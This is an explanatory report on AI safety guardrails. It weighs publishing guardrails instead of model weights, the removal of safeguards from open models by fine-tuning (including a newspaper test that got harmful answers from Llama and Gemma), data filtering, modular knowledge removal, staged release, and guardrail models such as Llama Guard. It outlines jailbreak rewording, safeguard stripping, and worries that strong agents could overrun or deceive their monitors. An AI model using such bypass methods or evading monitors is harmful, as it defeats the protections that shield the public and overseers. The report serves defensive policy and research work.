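# Safety guardrails as a separate layer: publishing guardrails instead of model weights, and how well layered safeguards resist misuse

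## Model weights, guardrails and the case for publishing only the guardrails

A safety guardrail is a component, separate from an AI model, that checks the requests going into the model and the answers or actions coming out, and can block them. Companies use guardrails to keep chatbots from helping with weapons or hacking, and to keep customer-service bots polite. Because guardrails are separate from models, one policy option is for developers to publish their guardrails for everyone to use and improve, while keeping the models private. Once published, a model that can help with serious crimes will help any criminal who downloads it, whereas a published guardrail is thought to mostly help people who want to filter requests and outputs.

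### Weights, built-in safeguards and guardrails

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. They hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, calls them "the fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behavior". Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose.

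An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and customers send it requests through an API (application programming interface), which the developer can monitor and shut off. There are many degrees of openness. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from an April 2024 workshop, points out that the licences of leading open models often restrict who may use them, and that some developers publish training data and code while others publish only weights. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio puts open weights roughly in the middle of the range, because the developer shares the weights and the code for running the model but not what an outsider would need to train it again.

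Developers can build a safeguard into a model's weights by training it to refuse harmful requests, or they can add a guardrail outside the weights. A guardrail is usually a classifier, a model (often a small one) that sorts text into categories such as allowed and forbidden. Until recently, a company that wanted its own classifier had to collect examples of forbidden text to train it, and collect new ones whenever its rules changed. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, describes a newer kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI published in late October 2025. It takes a written policy as part of its input, so a company can change the rules by editing a document.

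Bengio says a bad actor with an open-weight model can delete the lines of code that contain the safety conditions, or fine-tune the model until the safety training is gone. Removing a guardrail by deleting code takes no machine learning, while removing a built-in safeguard by fine-tuning takes only a little.

### Where a guardrail sits

An input guardrail checks a request before the model receives it. An output guardrail checks the answer, either when it is complete or while the model is still writing it. Guardrails can also check the model's internal activity. The model computes long lists of intermediate numbers to produce each word, and a small classifier trained on those numbers can detect a forbidden subject even when the wording looks innocent. Only someone who runs the model can access these numbers, so a customer who rents a model through an API cannot normally add this kind of guardrail.

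The last position matters for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Here the guardrail checks each proposed action before it takes effect. Bengio suggests using a predictor with no goals of its own as the guardrail. The predictor would estimate the probability of harm from each action an untrusted agent proposes, and the system would reject the action if the estimate is too high.

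For example, two users might send requests to a chatbot with all of these protections. One asks how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. The other, a nursing student, asks how the same virus spreads and how long a hospital should isolate a patient. The input classifier scores each request for likely harm, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold. The student's question scores low and goes through, but the first request scores high and never reaches the model.

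Suppose the first user rewords the request until its score falls below the threshold. The request becomes a jailbreak if it gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The model's built-in safeguard may still produce a refusal. If it does not, the output classifier checks the answer. Clever phrasing is less likely to get past this check, because a useful answer has to contain the dangerous steps however innocently the user worded the question. If the user has also asked an agent to order materials, the action guardrail checks that step too. The nursing student's question goes through the same checks, and any of them may block it by mistake, which is called a false positive. Lowering the thresholds blocks more harmful requests, but also more legitimate questions like the student's.

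Protections in sequence like this are called layered safeguards, and a made-up example shows their appeal. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and the misses are independent, all three miss the same request with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If each layer also independently blocks one harmless request in a hundred, the three together block about 3% of harmless requests (1 − 0.99³).

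The layers may not fail independently, because attackers look for wordings that get past all of them. The second layer's value depends on how often it misses requests that the first has already missed. If a single trick defeats all three layers, the chance of getting through is still one in ten, and the operator gets extra false positives with no added protection. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, which works on most or all requests in a forbidden field, so an attacker who finds one can ask anything in that field. Developers look for such faults by red teaming, in which they authorise people to attack the system and report what they find.

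### The operator decides

Whoever runs a model is its operator, and a guardrail protects only where the operator keeps it attached.

*Introducing any-guardrail*, a post from Mozilla.ai, presents a tool that gives many published guardrail models a common interface, so a programmer can swap one for another by changing a name in the code. Open Data Hub's *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails* documents a service that an operator can deploy to check a model's inputs and outputs. Both are convenient because they are separate from the model, but that also makes them easy to leave out. Improving a guardrail does not solve this problem. Bengio is working on one for which he claims mathematical guarantees, and he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that somebody who wanted to see AIs replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail".

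So a good deal depends on who the operator can be. Weights and guardrails can each be open or closed, which gives four arrangements:

| | Open guardrail | Closed guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | Meta's Llama models with Llama Guard | A hosting service that runs an open-weight model behind its own private filters |
| **Closed weights** | A rented closed model that a business surrounds with gpt-oss-safeguard | Anthropic's Claude with its constitutional classifiers |

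Meta offers Llama Guard, a downloadable model for filtering content, to people who build applications on open models, but they do not have to use it. Partnership on AI notes that a provider has little control over how others deploy an open model, which makes it hard to ensure that they follow its safety guidance. Llama Guard gives honest developers a useful filter for free, but it does not stop a criminal from downloading Llama without it.

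A hosting service with private filters does somewhat better. Partnership on AI assigns hosting services the task of moderating the models they carry. It observes that a host which runs models for its users can monitor them much as an application developer can, though it names no product that works this way. The filters apply only to that host's customers, not to someone who runs the same weights on their own hardware.

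When both the weights and the guardrails are closed, only the developer and its chosen partners run the model, and every customer has to go through the guardrails. Anthropic's Claude is the usual example. This protection is still imperfect, because customers can try jailbreaks and can fine-tune some closed models through the API.

The proposal favours keeping model weights closed and publishing the guardrail. OpenAI, the example in the table, does this only in part. It keeps its main models private and has published a classifier, but the classifier is one piece of its defences. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nolan that the company also has security staff who continually test its models' guardrails. A developer that followed the proposal in full would publish the guardrails it uses to protect its best model.

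### The argument for publishing guardrails and withholding weights

Put as an argument, the proposal needs five premises.

1. People who hold a model's published weights can remove its safeguards.
2. Guardrails work as separate parts, which developers can share without sharing the model.
3. Publishing guardrails helps defenders more than it helps attackers.
4. Layers of guardrails hold well enough to keep a closed model's misuse at an acceptable level.
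5. Withholding weights costs less than it saves.

Therefore developers should publish their guardrails and keep their weights private.

The half of the conclusion that favors publishing guardrails depends on premises 2 and 3, and the half that favors withholding weights depends on premises 1, 4 and 5. Premise 4 matters because if anyone who tried could bypass a closed model's guardrails, a criminal could misuse it almost as freely as an open model, and keeping the weights private would achieve little. A reader can accept either half and reject the other, and most people who call for open guardrails also want open weights.

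The least disputed premise in the case for publishing only guardrails is that people can remove the safeguards from published weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts thousands of models from which people have deliberately stripped the safeguards. Supporters of open weights mostly accept this premise and argue about what follows from it.

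Guardrails that check text work as separate parts, but this is much less true of guardrails that work on a model's internal activity. A classifier trained on one model's intermediate numbers will not normally work on another model, because that model's numbers mean different things. Publishing the classifier would therefore be of little use to anyone without the weights. If developers come to rely on guardrails of this kind, they will have less to share.

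Experts disagree about whether publishing guardrails helps defenders more than attackers. David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that publishing classifiers "can help attackers as well as defenders". An attacker with a private copy of the classifier can use software to try hundreds of thousands of prompts against it without the defender seeing any of the attempts. Attacks that researchers developed on open models have also sometimes worked against closed ones. Mavroudis accepts that publication does harm in the short term but expects it to strengthen defences in the long run, because more people will find and fix faults. This is the usual argument for openness in computer security. It assumes that someone fixes each fault and that operators install the fixed version.

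Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also favours publication. He told Nolan that he and his colleagues had come across, without looking for one, a method that bypassed the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time. He reasons that since determined attackers will succeed anyway, it makes sense to publish tools that stop the less determined. This supports premise 3 quite well, but it is also evidence against premise 4. If one method beats every developer's safeguards, their failures are far from independent, and the one-in-a-thousand calculation above does not apply. His remark dates from November 2025 and includes no detail about the method, so it cannot settle how well layered safeguards hold, but it shows that premises 3 and 4 need separate support, because evidence for one may weaken the other.

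Bengio has a different worry about layers, which is that the monitors companies now use are weak compared with the models they watch. He expects that very powerful agents will eventually overrun these monitors. Using the most capable agents as monitors would fix the weakness, but those agents might themselves be deceptive.

One argument for withholding weights is that release is irreversible, which even Thinking Machines Lab, a company that publishes its own weights, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). But withholding them has several drawbacks. Bengio says that open models speed up safety research, including his own group's, and spread power more widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open-weight models as the only kind that can truly belong to their users. Withholding can also hurt defenders. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* describes a 2026 cyberattack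 in which closed models failed to help the defence because of their guardrails, while an open model did help.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, doubts that withholding model weights prevents much misuse. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he argues that the power to cut off a misuser comes from the API contract, not the model, so it applies only to a laboratory's own customers. Two million open models are already on Hugging Face, and many developers of the strongest ones, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are largely beyond the US government's reach.

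This is a strong objection to the idea that American developers could make dangerous capabilities unavailable by withholding their weights, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that withholding delays access. Until an open model matches the best closed one, people can use the closed model's extra capabilities only through an operator, who may have guardrails in place. Astral Codex Ten puts the lead of closed models at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years. On that estimate, one developer's decision to withhold delays access by about half a year. Whether that justifies the losses from withholding depends on how dangerous the new capabilities are and on what defenders get done in the meantime.

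### Who has proposed it

No one seems to have made the whole argument under their own name, though someone may have done so in a little-noticed academic paper. There are several partial statements of it, and they support three different policies.

The closest early statement of the proposal to publish guardrails instead of weights is a forum post, *Thoughts on open source AI*, from the time when Llama 2 was the leading open model. Its author, who claims to endorse the idea only about 50%, borrows a practice from cryptography, where researchers who find a flaw give the affected parties time to fix it before they publish. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer would have to test what harm the model could do in public hands, disclose the results, and wait until society had defences. One example of a defence is a "widely-available open-source tool" that detects phishing (fraudulent messages)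 as sophisticated as the model can write. If nobody could defend against a capability, the weights would never be released. A commenter objected that the list of possible harms has no limit, so no developer could show that it had dealt with all of them, and the rule would amount to a ban.

Bengio accepts several of the premises. He warns that people can strip the safeguards from open models, and he wants better guardrails around the agents that companies already run. But he has not concluded that developers should publish guardrails and withhold weights, and one of his other views counts against it. He told Wiblin that catastrophic concentration of power now seems to him even more likely than an accidental loss of control, and that one or two companies or governments should not control very strong AI. Unless something offsets it, withholding weights leaves the strongest models with the few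 companies that can afford to train them.

Perhaps few people want to be known for arguing that model weights should be withheld. Astral Codex Ten reported that nobody admitted to leading the opposition to open weights in the summer of 2026. Most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral.

Thinking Machines Lab takes the same risks seriously but proposes a rival policy of widening access in steps, with options such as a monitored API, fine-tuning on the company's own computers, and early access for vetted defenders. At each step the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Before releasing its model Inkling, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. *Beyond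 the Binary* (2026), the scholarly version of the Centre for Future Generations' report, also makes release depend on demonstrated safety. Both policies would let a developer withhold weights only until the evidence supports releasing them.

**Guardrails alongside weights.** Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (3 November 2025) makes the clearest call for open guardrails. It welcomes gpt-oss-safeguard, saying that "safety cannot scale if it remains proprietary". It argues that when a few companies write the rules in private, everyone inherits their blind spots, and users can't see or fix the failures. It doesn't ask anyone to withhold a model. Krikorian reports that supporters of open models founded an alliance in July 2026 to build and share open safety tools, again with no suggestion that the tools should replace the weights. The case for publishing guardrails alongside weights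 needs only premises 2 and 3, but publishing both does nothing about an operator who leaves the guardrail off.

**Guardrails shared among laboratories.** Developers could also exchange guardrails, and reports of the attacks that defeat them, without publishing either. Attackers would not get a copy to practise on, which meets Krueger's objection. Trager's finding gives the laboratories a reason to share, because each could learn from the others about a method that works against all of them. The drawback is that outsiders can neither use the guardrails nor inspect them. Sharing may also make the defences more alike. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted by Nolan, warned that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, it would institutionalise one particular view of safety. Uniformity is a security risk as well as a political one, because if every laboratory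 ran the same classifier, an attacker who got past it once would have got past it everywhere.

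## Safeguards inside published weights and how long they last

The case for withholding weights starts from the claim that people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. In May 2026 a newspaper and the AI safety group Alice tested this claim, and the results appeared in the Financial Times article *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

The newspaper used a publicly available program to remove the built-in safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original refuses, including one about the lethal dose of the poison ricin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about spreading chlorine gas through a crowded indoor space. It also wrote stories describing child sexual abuse and code for stealing credit card details. The newspaper did not report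 how long it took to remove Gemma 3's safeguards.

The newspaper's account is good evidence that refusals disappear quickly. It is weaker evidence that the models' answers would help someone make weapons, because the newspaper did not report whether experts had checked them or how much they added to what a search engine finds. The abuse stories, however, are harmful regardless of their accuracy.

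The program's author told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which users had downloaded 13 million times. He also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and the 13 million downloads could come from far fewer people, many of them just curious. But there is little doubt that safeguards have become easier to remove. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that removing them once took an informed and persistent person and is now much easier for an average one.

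Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own models before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses each model's capabilities and does not release one that poses a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta claimed that the safeguards would last. Both companies were in effect relying on their models not being capable enough to do great harm without safeguards.

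### Why the holder can always remove them

Llama is not unusually weak. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to what anyone who has the weights can do: change any number in the model, run it without the filters that came with it, and keep and share copies whatever the developer later decides.

Changing the weights is an effective way to remove safeguards because refusal training changes so few of the model's abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin wrapper of new behaviour around abilities that survive underneath. A little more fine-tuning brings them back. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist this, but attackers can consistently undo the existing ones within several hundred fine-tuning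 steps. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a batch of examples. Honest users sometimes undo safeguards by accident while adapting a model to their own work.

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations calls for more research into tamper-resistant training and into encrypting weights so that only someone with a key can modify the model. Results so far are discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues left a prominent tamper-resistant method out of their experiments because earlier studies had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can at best make removal onerous. On that view, safeguards should be judged by how much effort it takes to remove them, and removal that takes ten minutes on ordinary hardware requires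 almost none.

A developer that finds a fault after publishing a model's weights cannot correct the copies people have already downloaded. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's closed GPT-4o model had made it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not do this for every copy of its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, if it found a similar fault. Casper and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

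### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Developers can use data filtering to remove text on a dangerous subject from the training data before training begins. If the model never learns the dangerous information, an attacker who removes its refusals gains little.

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering on biology by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A keyword list flagged documents containing at least two suspect terms, and a small classifier then picked out which of those to drop. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training did. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set's documents.

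To measure the effect without handling real weapons information, the team used a public set of biology questions as a stand-in. They discarded questions that other models could answer from the list of options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they beat chance but did worse than an unfiltered model. The team found no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge.

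The researchers then tried to train the knowledge back in, using 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not restore any of the filtered knowledge.

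Filtering can turn an attack that takes minutes into one that needs a suitable collection of text, rented hardware and some skill. A well-funded group could still manage that, and the team cautions that a better attack might recover more than its own did. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size and lacked the training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions.

Other attempts at filtering have been less successful. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33%, and the model kept its useful abilities. The reduction was worthwhile, but much of the harmful knowledge remained. OpenAI also filtered the training data of its gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues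 cite a study that found one implementation of filtering ineffective on those models. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot, but say comparison is difficult because developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing power the filtering used.

Filtering out virology to keep it from terrorists also keeps it from every other user, including a vaccine laboratory that wants to run an open model on its own computers. A developer could train one model with the virology and another without it, but each extra version requires another full training run.

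### Confining knowledge to removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that avoids the extra runs. Researchers at AE Studio, a software and AI alignment company, developed it in collaboration with Anthropic. The method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), aims to collect each kind of dangerous knowledge in its own part of the model during training, so that the developer can delete that part afterwards.

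A language model consists of many layers, and GRAM adds several small groups of artificial neurons to each layer, one group for each dangerous field. The groups for one field, taken across all the layers, make up that field's module. Suppose the fields are virology and cybersecurity. The output of each enlarged layer is then

output = core(x) + m₁ · virology(x) + m₂ · cybersecurity(x)

where x is the layer's input, "core" is the general-purpose part, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

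When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to its predictions. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, so most of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. When the model trains on general text, training always updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one. Setting m₁ to 0 after training removes the virology knowledge.

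Developers can choose how often the core learns from dangerous text. If it never did, the separation would be cleaner, but the model would be worse at virology with the module on. In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues let the core learn from half of the dangerous batches.

They measured success with a score called the compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one they trained on all the data. If a model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training, its compute ratio on virology is 0.5. A good result is a ratio near 1 for subjects the developer keeps and a low ratio for subjects the developer removes.

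A small trial used 2 million computer-written children's stories to train a model of 26 million parameters, with separate modules for four of the 48 story topics. With the module for stories about aliens on, GRAM scored 0.99 on that topic, the same as a model trained on filtered data. On a removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. These ratios are high for a removed topic because children's stories share most of their language, which a model can learn from the other 44 topics.

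The more realistic experiment used models of 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code, with about 40 million tokens each. The team compared GRAM with these alternatives:

- filtering, with a separate model for each combination of subjects;
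- add-ons, in which a developer trains a filtered model and then attaches a small set of extra weights for each dangerous subject;
- separate fine-tuned copies of a filtered model, one for each subject;
- unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a model that has already learned it.

GRAM and the add-ons did about as well as filtering at both keeping and removing a model's knowledge of a subject, with a fifth as much training. The saving is smaller for a developer that wants only one public and one private version, because filtering would then need two training runs instead of five. With four modules to switch on or off, one GRAM model has 16 configurations. GRAM still worked well with all its modules on, whereas the add-ons interfered with one another.

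GRAM's advantage was clearest when the team hid the labels on half of the training data, as might happen when a developer can't sort everything correctly. Filtering and the add-ons then scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, so the model had still learned most of that knowledge. GRAM scored 0.60. The team's unconfirmed explanation is that once a module begins to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

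#### Training the knowledge back in

Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on text from the removed subjects to see whether the removal would last. Filtering, the add-ons and GRAM all held up well, but the models that had undergone unlearning recovered most of the supposedly erased knowledge.

This was a small attack, though. It used about half a million tokens per subject, which is roughly 1% of the full model's training text on that subject and about 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. The team says the attack represents a limited adversary and expects that a larger effort would recover part of the knowledge, even from filtered models. In a company press release (2026), AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, said the result held even when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in, but he did not mention this limitation.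 The release also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who named the research in a July policy statement as work that may make open models safer.

The team also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, models with a subject removed fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on that subject, and fine-tuning recovered less. The weaker recovery is partly due to the test design, because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew. In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. For misuse, what a model can do matters more than how far it lags behind an unrestricted model of its own size, so the favourable trend does not show that a very large model with its modules removed would be safe to publish.

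It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. If the method worked at full scale, a developer could publish the weights without the dangerous modules and offer the complete model to vetted users through an API.

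### Misuse that missing knowledge does not prevent

This approach helps more with some of the answers the Financial Times obtained than with others. A developer could in principle filter out detailed knowledge of poisons and chemical weapons. Code for stealing credit card details is harder to filter out, because it draws on the same programming skill that makes the model useful. The abuse stories need hardly any special knowledge, only a model that can write fiction and doesn't refuse. Fraudulent messages, harassment and propaganda also need hardly any special knowledge.

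O'Brien and colleagues attribute the difference to the distinction between knowledge and propensities. Removing documents works for precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of the training data, but a tendency to write abuse or go along with harmful requests does not depend on precise facts. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to misuse, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to harmful behaviour to recognise and refuse it. Ethayarajh similarly worries that filtering could leave models too "naive" to notice malicious use.

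Hacking is probably the most important hard case for filtering. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as attacking and defending computer systems. GRAM's cybersecurity module does not settle the question, because it learned from academic papers while ordinary code stayed in the general data. A model might still learn to find security flaws from that code, as a good programmer could without reading a security paper. The team also measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers, not whether it could break into computer systems.

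Users can also restore filtered knowledge by supplying it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing each answer, and the models then did well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text made them fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little here, since a person who can search for the abstract could simply read it. That is fair for an expert, but a beginner may need the model to explain the abstract.

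More capable models may eventually be able to work out the missing knowledge for themselves, without the abstract. A LessWrong question, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises this possibility. No experiment described here tests it, and models with 5 or 7 billion parameters would be unsuitable for doing so.

### Releasing in tiers and stages

If people can easily remove a model's refusals, and can remove the limits on its knowledge with more effort, its developer has to judge before release how much harm it could do without those safeguards. Proposals for tiered or staged release are attempts to specify the evidence needed for that judgment.

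In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations proposes that outside bodies set the standard. Government AI safety institutes would define risk thresholds and publish their methods, and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help write specific threat scenarios. Evaluators would then test what a model can do in those scenarios. The centre gives the safety case as an example of a suitable framework. A safety case is a structured argument that links precise claims about a system's safety to evidence.

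The result would determine the tier. Most models could stay fully open. A model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as UK Biobank, a store of medical data, shares its records with approved scientists. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment for using the model without getting the weights. If nobody could show that a model was safe to release, the developer would withhold it.

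The middle tier looks like the weak point because one leaked copy of a model's weights amounts to a full public release, whereas UK Biobank can survive an occasional leak. A sandbox avoids this because the weights never leave the developer's computers, but researchers can do less with it than with their own copy.

Thinking Machines Lab leaves the decision with the developer. The company would test which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easy it is to use for them, and what happens when someone removes the guardrails. It would also assess society's defences, including whether organisations can patch their systems in time and catch attacks in progress. A model that is too risky today could become acceptable once defences have improved enough.

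The company that released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026 tested it for weapons and hacking risks, ordinary misuse, and its responses to harmful requests mixed with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages and across text, images and sound. Among the outside testers, Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage by the model itself, while FAR.AI tested weapons and hacking abilities. The company's fine-tuning test matters most for an open release, because people strip refusals so quickly that results for the unaltered model describe a version an attacker will not be using.

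The company compared Inkling's risks with those of existing open models. This is sensible for one release but can mislead over many, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. A series of small increases in risk could lead to a dangerous model without any developer finding that its own release added much. The company acknowledges that passing this comparison is not enough, and it also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use.

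Inkling's release did little to test the intermediate stages. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the full weights were already on Hugging Face when Thinking Machines presented the model on 15 July, and users could also fine-tune it on the company's own service. The company held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had tested them, and released them by the end of the month.

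Neither proposal works on a developer that declines to take part. The Centre for Future Generations observes in a separate essay that after one developer tested an open model under its own framework, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. They may have tested carefully in private, but outsiders cannot verify this without a common standard.

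## Published guardrail models: Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and ROOST

Companies have published guardrail models since 2023, usually alongside open-weight models rather than in place of them. Their experience is relevant to whether guardrails work as separate parts and whether publishing them helps defenders more than attackers, two premises of the argument for open guardrails.

### Llama Guard and its list of harms

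Meta published Llama Guard in December 2023. Companies could already rent filters built to moderate online posts, but Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) found in *Llama Guard* that these were a poor fit for chatbots. Each filter enforced a fixed policy, customers could not retrain it, and none distinguished a user's question from a chatbot's answer.

Llama Guard is the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 language model, fine-tuned to label conversations instead of continuing them. Its standard list has six kinds of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

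To check a conversation, an application puts four things into one input:

1. the list of harms, with a description of what is and isn't acceptable under each;
2. an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's;
3. the conversation;
4. the format for the answer.

Llama Guard then outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and adds a category code to "unsafe" results. The application can also use the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as a score and set its own threshold for blocking.

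In the team's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The right output is "safe" if the application is checking the user's message, because the question breaks no rule, but "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning if it is checking the chatbot's reply.

For training data, the team took opening messages from a dataset that Anthropic had released, generated answers with a Llama model, and had Meta's red team label both. This produced 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers, spread very unevenly across categories. Criminal planning accounts for 3,915 of the prompts, and guns and illegal weapons for only 166, though that category also includes explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents. A model can't learn much about biological weapons from a fraction of 166 examples, so the first Llama Guard was more a tool for everyday moderation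 than a defence against catastrophic misuse.

Some of the rules are also debatable. When a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any answer that does not link to health resources counts as unsafe, even an entirely supportive one. A counselling service might reasonably want a different rule.

Operators can change the list of categories to some extent. During training, the team deleted categories from some inputs, and when it deleted the one the text violated, it changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught the model to apply only the categories it was given. On a test set from OpenAI, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own list, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with a few examples of each category added (1 would be perfect). These gains are small. *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety tests for reasoning models, classes all four generations of Llama Guard as unable to support custom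 categories. That is a little harsh on the original, but Meta did train it on a single set of definitions.

### Supplying the policy with each request

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It takes the operator's written policy as part of its input and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so the operator can see how it applied the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts the model with traditional classifiers, which never receive the policy and have to infer it from labelled examples.

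OpenAI first built the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained a model on labelling tasks with many policies and rewarded it for matching human experts' judgments, so that it would learn to apply unfamiliar policies. The published version has no built-in policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a rival guardrail, had to supply one to test it.

A message from the programming tutorial *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) shows what difference the policy makes. The message asks for a plan to simulate credential stuffing inside an isolated training lab. In credential stuffing, attackers try stolen passwords on many accounts. Suppose two companies that use gpt-oss-safeguard both receive this message.

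Suppose a bank runs a public support chat, and its policy forbids help with attacks on accounts, whatever reason the customer gives. If a customer asks for an attack plan and says it is for training, the model should reason that the policy forbids the request and makes no exception for training, then return a violation.

A security company runs an assistant for its own engineers. Its policy allows exercises on isolated systems and forbids anything aimed at outsiders. The model should allow the message because it names an isolated lab. If the same engineer asked for a plan to attack a competitor's login page, the model would classify the request as a violation under both companies' policies.

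Llama Guard with its standard list would give the bank and the security company the same answer, which would suit one of them poorly. But gpt-oss-safeguard receives only the text, so it can't check that the lab exists or that the user is an engineer. The security company's policy is therefore reasonable only if the company controls who can log in.

Reasoning also takes time and computing power. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they flag. It sometimes shows the user the answer while the check is still running, then intervenes if necessary. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches. A small company that wanted to check every message this way would face similar computing costs in proportion to its traffic.

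### How accurate they are

Most developers report a guardrail's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of blocked messages that really were harmful. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guardrail blocked. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and a guardrail blocks 80 of the harmful messages and 20 harmless ones. Precision and recall are both 80%, so F1 is 80% too.

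This number depends heavily on how common harmful messages are in the test. If the same guardrail checks 10,000 messages of which 100 are harmful, it still blocks 80 harmful ones, but at the same error rate it also blocks 220 harmless ones. Precision falls to 27% and F1 to 40%. Harmful messages make up about half of many test sets but surely a smaller share of ordinary customers' traffic, so an operator should expect many more of the blocked messages to be false alarms than a published F1 score suggests.

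#### OpenAI's own figures

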